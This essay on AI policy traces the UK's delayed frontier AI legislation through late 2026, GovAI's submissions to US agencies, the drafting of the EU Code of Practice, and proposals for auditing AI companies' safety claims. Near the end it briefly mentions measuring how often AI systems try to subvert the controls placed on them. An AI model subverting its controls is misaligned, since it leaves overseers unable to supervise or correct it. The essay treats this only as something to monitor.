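Ritchie and colleagues describe how the UK repeatedly accepted the case for rules on frontier AI and then put them off. In February 2024, Sunak's government said it expected every country to eventually want binding requirements for the most capable systems, but that existing regulators were enough for now. Labour won that summer's election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who in opposition had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man", became technology secretary and began speaking of "humility" towards companies that outspent the British state on innovation. A year after the election, there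 was still no bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing investment, especially from the US.

They proposed an independent regulator for frontier AI companies, which would enforce three duties:

- Safety. A company must not impose intolerable risks on society when it develops or releases a model.
- Cybersecurity. It must take measures to stop people stealing the model.
- Transparency. It must give relevant information to regulators, users and the developers who build on its model.

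The regulator would let companies choose their own methods, following the principles-based approach Anderljung had recommended in 2024. It would supervise companies and could take enforcement action, though Ritchie and colleagues didn't specify what kind. They didn't propose licensing, which Anderljung had called his favourite regime two years earlier.

Training compute would probably determine which companies were covered. Ritchie and colleagues offered three cut-offs: more compute than any released model had used, 10²⁶ FLOP, or anything within a factor of ten of the largest model at the time. A moving cut-off tracks the leading models, so unlike a fixed number, it eventually excludes older models, even if they are still dangerous. They expected that the regulator would have to adjust the threshold and perhaps also consider a model's training data, capabilities or number of users.

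They leaned towards keeping the AI Security Institute separate from the regulator, though some people wanted it to take on that role. The institute relies on companies' cooperation for its research, and they might be less open with a body that could punish them. This would matter even more if the Trump administration treated foreign rules for American models as overreach. The institute could instead give the regulator expert advice, in a role similar to the National Cyber Security Centre's. The drawback is that two public bodies would have to compete for the same few experts.

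Ritchie and colleagues took the economic objection seriously, since Labour had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7. They answered that most of the gains from AI will come from using it, and that competition should pass much of the value on to users. Rules for a few developers therefore need not harm the economy much, but a serious accident might if it damaged public trust in AI, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did lasting damage to trust in nuclear power.

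Britain's small market is a harder problem. Anderljung had explained to 80,000 Hours that a large market can influence products elsewhere, because a company that has spent a lot on a model would rather sell the same one everywhere. It may just leave a small market with awkward rules. The chapter acknowledges this and recommends that the UK align its requirements with the EU's and with the commitments companies had made at Seoul. Compliance would then be cheap, and Britain's main addition would be checking that companies kept their existing commitments.

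The chapter also covers copyright, discrimination, unemployment and other subjects that critics said the frontier agenda crowded out. Its section on AI agents, systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, discusses a liability problem that soon became practical. Under British law, liability often depends on what a person knew or intended, but someone who sets an agent to work may not know what it will do. Ritchie and colleagues wanted general principles on who is responsible for an agent's actions, so that Parliament wouldn't have to amend dozens of laws one by one.

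### The government's position in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the UK had another prime minister, Andy Burnham, and an AI minister in the cabinet, Kanishka Narayan, but still no frontier AI law. Pressure for a law was growing after reports that agents built by American AI companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies abroad. At the Labour conference in September, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

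Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim was overstated, because a developer who copies works without permission mainly risks a civil lawsuit. A bigger gap in the argument is that, as Ritchie and colleagues had noted a year earlier, a company can train its model in a country that allows the copying and then offer it in Britain. Copyright law does not address the risks of such a model.

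On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to legislate "wherever necessary" but put more weight on expert institutions. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government created inspectors to enforce them. The example also supports his critics, because the factory inspectors had a law to enforce and the AI Security Institute has none.

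The same day, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. He said he would also consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, could better protect essential services. In September, Howse (2026) had reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers had been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

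The government, which had resisted an AI bill, then proposed a new clause for that other bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is the closest the government has come to the supervision that Ritchie and colleagues proposed, though they wanted an independent regulator to do it.

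In November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in the UK's framework. For example, nobody can compel a company to give the AI Security Institute access to a model before release, and companies have no general duty to report serious incidents. The MPs also wanted a power to halt deployment, controls on how companies use models internally, and better protection for whistleblowers. Their list is closer to what Anderljung and his co-authors proposed in 2023 than to the lighter regime he supported in 2025.

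Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law. Days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

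This is the small-market problem that Ritchie and colleagues had conceded. It is most serious for rules that only Britain imposes. Leading developers already have to assess and reduce severe risks under the EU's AI Act, so a British law with the same duties would give them little new reason to leave. A power to halt a release or inspect a company's internal models could give them a stronger reason, and the clause in the cyber bill may be the first test of whether companies would withdraw.

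## Submissions to US agencies and the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

Anderljung co-wrote at least seven submissions to US agencies between April 2022 and May 2024, though he has held no known post in the US government. He had a more direct role in the EU, as one of the people in charge of drafting the Code of Practice.

### Catastrophic risk in NIST's framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance that American companies mostly adopt by choice. In March 2022 it published a first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) mainly criticised the draft for neglecting unlikely but enormous harms. They asked NIST to restore a passage on catastrophic risks from its concept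 paper, published three months earlier.

They also wanted separate headings for misuse and for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. They thought organisations should start with the intentions of a system's users or operators, because "human values" would be harder to turn into a practical requirement. They suggested that an internal audit team check whether the framework was improving anything, since some organisations might follow it only as a formality. They urged NIST to keep a line inviting organisations to ask whether they should build a system at all, because a company that has already spent heavily on a system will be tempted to release it.

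Anderljung signed these comments as GovAI's head of policy on 29 April 2022. He therefore either held that job and his Cabinet Office post at the same time, or spent less of the year in government than the other dates allow.

The final version, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), tells organisations to safely stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. But its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include no separate heading for misuse or alignment. Others also made GovAI's main request. Researchers at UC Berkeley (2021) had raised global catastrophes with NIST seven months before GovAI did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked for more emphasis on them in its comments on the same draft, as did the Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework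 Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022).

### Audits and the NTIA

In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications and technology policy, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) focused on outside audits of foundation models. Anderljung was the third of its four authors.

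They argued that companies' interests differ from the public's and that even the developers know little about what their models can do. But they admitted that audits would be hard to carry out because few people had the skills, outsiders often lacked access to the models, and nobody had established what a model should have to do to pass. They suggested having several auditors examine the same company and comparing their findings. France already requires listed companies to have two firms audit their accounts jointly and point out any disagreements. To improve access, Thornton and colleagues proposed a secure research interface through which the most trusted auditors could inspect training data, compare versions of a model and fine-tune it.

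They recommended some immediate steps, such as supporting standards and funding tools for secure access. They also recommended that the government "soon" require outside audits of both models and company governance, before and after release. It should also set minimum cybersecurity standards, they said, and be able to block a release or pause the training of a sufficiently harmful model.

NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and inspections of high-risk models and systems, both before release and on an ongoing basis, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. This was close to GovAI's proposal, which had asked for audits of foundation models generally. NTIA's version was limited to high-risk models, but it also covered other kinds of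 high-risk systems. NTIA (2024) grouped its advice into eight sets of recommendations, none of which is a power to pause training.

The resemblance is weak evidence that GovAI changed anyone's mind. NTIA received more than 1,400 comments, and Goodman devoted a chapter to points on which many commenters agreed. NTIA had also been thinking about audits before GovAI wrote to it, because it had asked in its request which existing laws requiring audits were most useful. The resemblance does show that an American agency was willing to endorse something close to what GovAI wanted. Better evidence of influence would be a detail that few others had suggested, such as the French system of joint audits, or a passage that NTIA rewrote after reading the submission.

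The recommendation was not binding, since NTIA had no power to impose audits on AI developers. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, objected in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that businesses would hire auditors and lawyers instead of engineers, and preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. The shortage of auditors that Thornton and colleagues described strengthens this objection in the short run, but the objection is a weaker answer to their point that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own model.

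### National priorities and the executive order

In 2023, the White House science office (OSTP) asked for advice on a national AI strategy in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. GovAI's reply, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, has the same title. It is dated 7 July, the same week as the paper on frontier regulation, and condenses much of that paper.

On compute, it repeats two requests that Anderljung had made to the British government earlier that year, for reports of large training runs and for checks on cloud customers. It adds that developers could give a government body direct access to a model shortly before release. Schuett and colleagues also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on advanced chips. To catch smugglers, the bureau could keep a register of chips and randomly check that they were still where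 the buyer had said. Anderljung and Heim had sent separate comments on those export controls and offered a confidential version on request, so the public record of this advice is incomplete.

Anderljung and his three co-authors were more cautious about licensing than he was in his 80,000 Hours interview. They called it promising but weren't sure that the next generation of models would warrant it. Because all four had to agree on the submission, it is a poor guide to what any one of them would have proposed alone.

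In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Both measures resemble what GovAI had asked for in July. But an order from January 2021 had already directed the department to propose checks on cloud customers as a defence against cyberattacks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

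While it was in force, the order gave NIST a list of tasks, including guidance on generative AI. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) explain how a developer should decide whether to release a model. The developer should first write down which test results would mean the model is too dangerous without further safeguards. This rule is clear, but following it may still leave too much risk, so the developer should also estimate how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster and compare the estimate with a limit set beforehand. For example, it might release a model only if doing so raised the chance of a biological attack on American soil by no more than 0.1%.

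Nuclear regulators combine the two methods, with a long list of specific rules and a numerical limit on the risk of a radiation leak. They have decades of data on how reactor parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung accepted that risk would be difficult to estimate and that the methods were immature. They considered the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published by then a step in the right direction but insufficient.

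NIST's draft guidance followed that spring and listed 12 risks from generative AI. Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on NIST’s Draft Profile on Generative AI*, suggested six more: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control and election interference. By collective failure they meant harm that builds up across many uses, as when many employers screen applicants with models that share the same bias. They also pointed out that NIST had marked several hundred actions as "foundational", too many for a company to know where to start. The final guidance in July still had 12 risk categories, and none of the six suggestions was among them.

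### Testimony to legislatures

Anderljung probably did not testify to Congress or Parliament between 2023 and 2025. GovAI's annual reports for those years describe its dealings with policymakers in some detail, and they mention his meetings in Washington and his role in drafting the EU Code of Practice but no testimony. GovAI seeks donations, so it would have had good reason to mention any testimony he gave.

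Anton Korinek, an economist and a lead author on "Frontier AI Regulation", appeared for GovAI at the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings between senators and invited experts. He gave a statement on AI and jobs there in November 2023.

The paper reached both houses of Congress through other witnesses. GovAI links to written testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, and by Samuel Hammond, an economist, to the House Oversight Committee that December. Bengio cited the paper within three weeks of its publication. The testimony doesn't show what legislators thought of it.

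### How EU rules spread abroad

Before he helped write the EU Code of Practice, Anderljung studied whether EU rules would matter outside Europe. He and Charlotte Siegmann published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* in 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft. The legal scholar Anu Bradford had coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's tendency to set standards for the rest of the world.

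Siegmann and Anderljung distinguished two ways EU rules can spread abroad. In the *de facto* version, a company follows the rules outside the EU because that is cheaper than maintaining two products. In the *de jure* version, other governments pass similar laws.

Whether a company keeps one product or two depends partly on how early in development the versions would have to diverge. If the EU only requires a chatbot to tell people that they are talking to a machine, the developer can easily add the notice for European users alone. If the EU regulates training data, the developer might have to train a second model to offer a different version elsewhere. The effect also requires that the EU's market be valuable enough to keep companies from leaving and that its regulators be able to enforce the rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect especially likely for large American technology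 companies whose products the Act would class as high-risk.

Governments might copy the EU because a finished law is a convenient model. Companies can also press them to do so, since a firm that already pays to comply may want its domestic rivals to pay too.

Later events are consistent with this account but don't prove it. For example, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require safety frameworks. But the companies made their promises at Seoul before either text was written, so California and the EU may both have built on the same industry practice.

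### Drafting the Code of Practice

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, set out duties for general-purpose models in only a few lines. It left details, such as how much testing would be enough, to a code of practice. The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups signed up to comment.

The experts worked in four groups. The first three covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, and technical safeguards (led by Bengio). The fourth covered how companies manage and govern risk internally. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired it, and Anderljung and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, were vice-chairs. Anderljung had made related recommendations before. He asked NIST in 2022 to recommend internal audits, and in 2024 to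 recommend that developers publish their safety policies.

The chairs and vice-chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025, collecting written comments and holding meetings in between. They missed the official deadline of 2 May and finished on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

The finished code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the much longer chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. Such a company has to do roughly the following:

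- Write a safety framework that sets out, in advance, what level of risk it will accept and how it will decide.
- Assess each model for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.
- Add safeguards if the risk is too high, and hold back or withdraw the model if they aren't enough.
- Protect the model's weights from theft.
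- Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, usually including evaluations by independent outsiders.
- Report serious incidents, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

The company must also make particular people responsible for managing risk, give them enough resources, and not retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities. These provisions are closest to the subject of Anderljung's group. The origin of the idea of fixing acceptable risk in advance is less clear. He had recommended it to NIST in February 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing a version of it, and in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to do it too.

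### Signatories, objections and enforcement

Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

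Google signed the code but warned that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe, particularly if they exposed trade secrets or departed from EU copyright law. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the EU that July to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

Campaigners made the opposite complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, argued that the big developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process over the third draft, which it thought did too little to protect access to reliable information. Others objected that the draft made it optional to assess risks such as large-scale discrimination. Under the final text, companies are to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but these are not among the four risks that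 every company must assess. People around GovAI had faced the same dispute over catastrophic and everyday harms in Britain, and here the drafters set firmer requirements for the catastrophic ones.

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers include something close to the authority over harmful models that GovAI had asked the US government for in 2023.

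### Can outsiders check a company's safety claims?

Both the code and the new American state laws rely heavily on documents that companies write about themselves. Several papers that Anderljung co-wrote from 2024 onwards deal with how outsiders could judge the quality of those documents.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung, proposes grading the text of an AI company's safety policy from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 more specific indicators to guide the graders. Some criteria concern whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and others concern whether the company is likely to follow it and whether outsiders could find out. The paper suggests grading by survey, audit or Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, see one another's reasons and grade again. A rubric makes vague policies easier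 to criticise, but a company can get a good grade for a promise it later breaks unless the graders have access to information from inside the company.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, which GovAI's profile of Anderljung lists among his publications, examines one way a company could keep its promise and still make the world less safe. Companies assessing a model increasingly look at marginal risk, meaning how much risk the model adds to a baseline that may include what competitors have already released. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for instance, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

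GovAI identified concerns with policies that let a company lower its protections because of a competitor's release, and planned more work on the problem for 2026. For example, company A might release a model that gives some help to people planning cyberattacks. Company B, which has a similar model, might then conclude that releasing it without safeguards adds almost no risk, since attackers can already use A's. Company A could then compare its next, slightly stronger model with B's. Each step looks small, but the total risk keeps growing. The companies do have a real argument, because safeguards inconvenience honest users and do little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

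*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper with many authors led by Miles Brundage, returns to the proposal that GovAI had made to NTIA. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Brundage and his co-authors define four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditors still take a good deal on trust. At the highest, they would check continuously and be able to detect a company that was trying to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because the methods needed for the upper levels don't fully exist yet.

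In NTIA's recommendation and in many laws, "independent audit" can mean anything from a week of reading company documents to months inside the company. The levels address this weakness, but they don't specify who pays the auditors. Auditors chosen and paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient, so Thornton and colleagues wanted a third party to help select auditors and decide what they could publish.

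*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), led by GovAI's Alan Chan, applies the same concern to companies that use AI to build better AI. Benchmarks can show that a model can do a research task, but not how much of a company's research it does or whether staff can still supervise the work. Chan, Anderljung and their co-authors proposed measures that companies could track over time. One is the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than people, since a rising share may mean that AI is replacing researchers. Others are how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert the controls on them.

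No single measure is conclusive. For example, a company may spend more on compute because it is training larger models. Several measures together would be stronger evidence. But companies own almost all of the data, and they might not want to reveal that their research is speeding up. Chan and his co-authors therefore recommended that companies and outside organisations begin collecting the figures, with support from governments.
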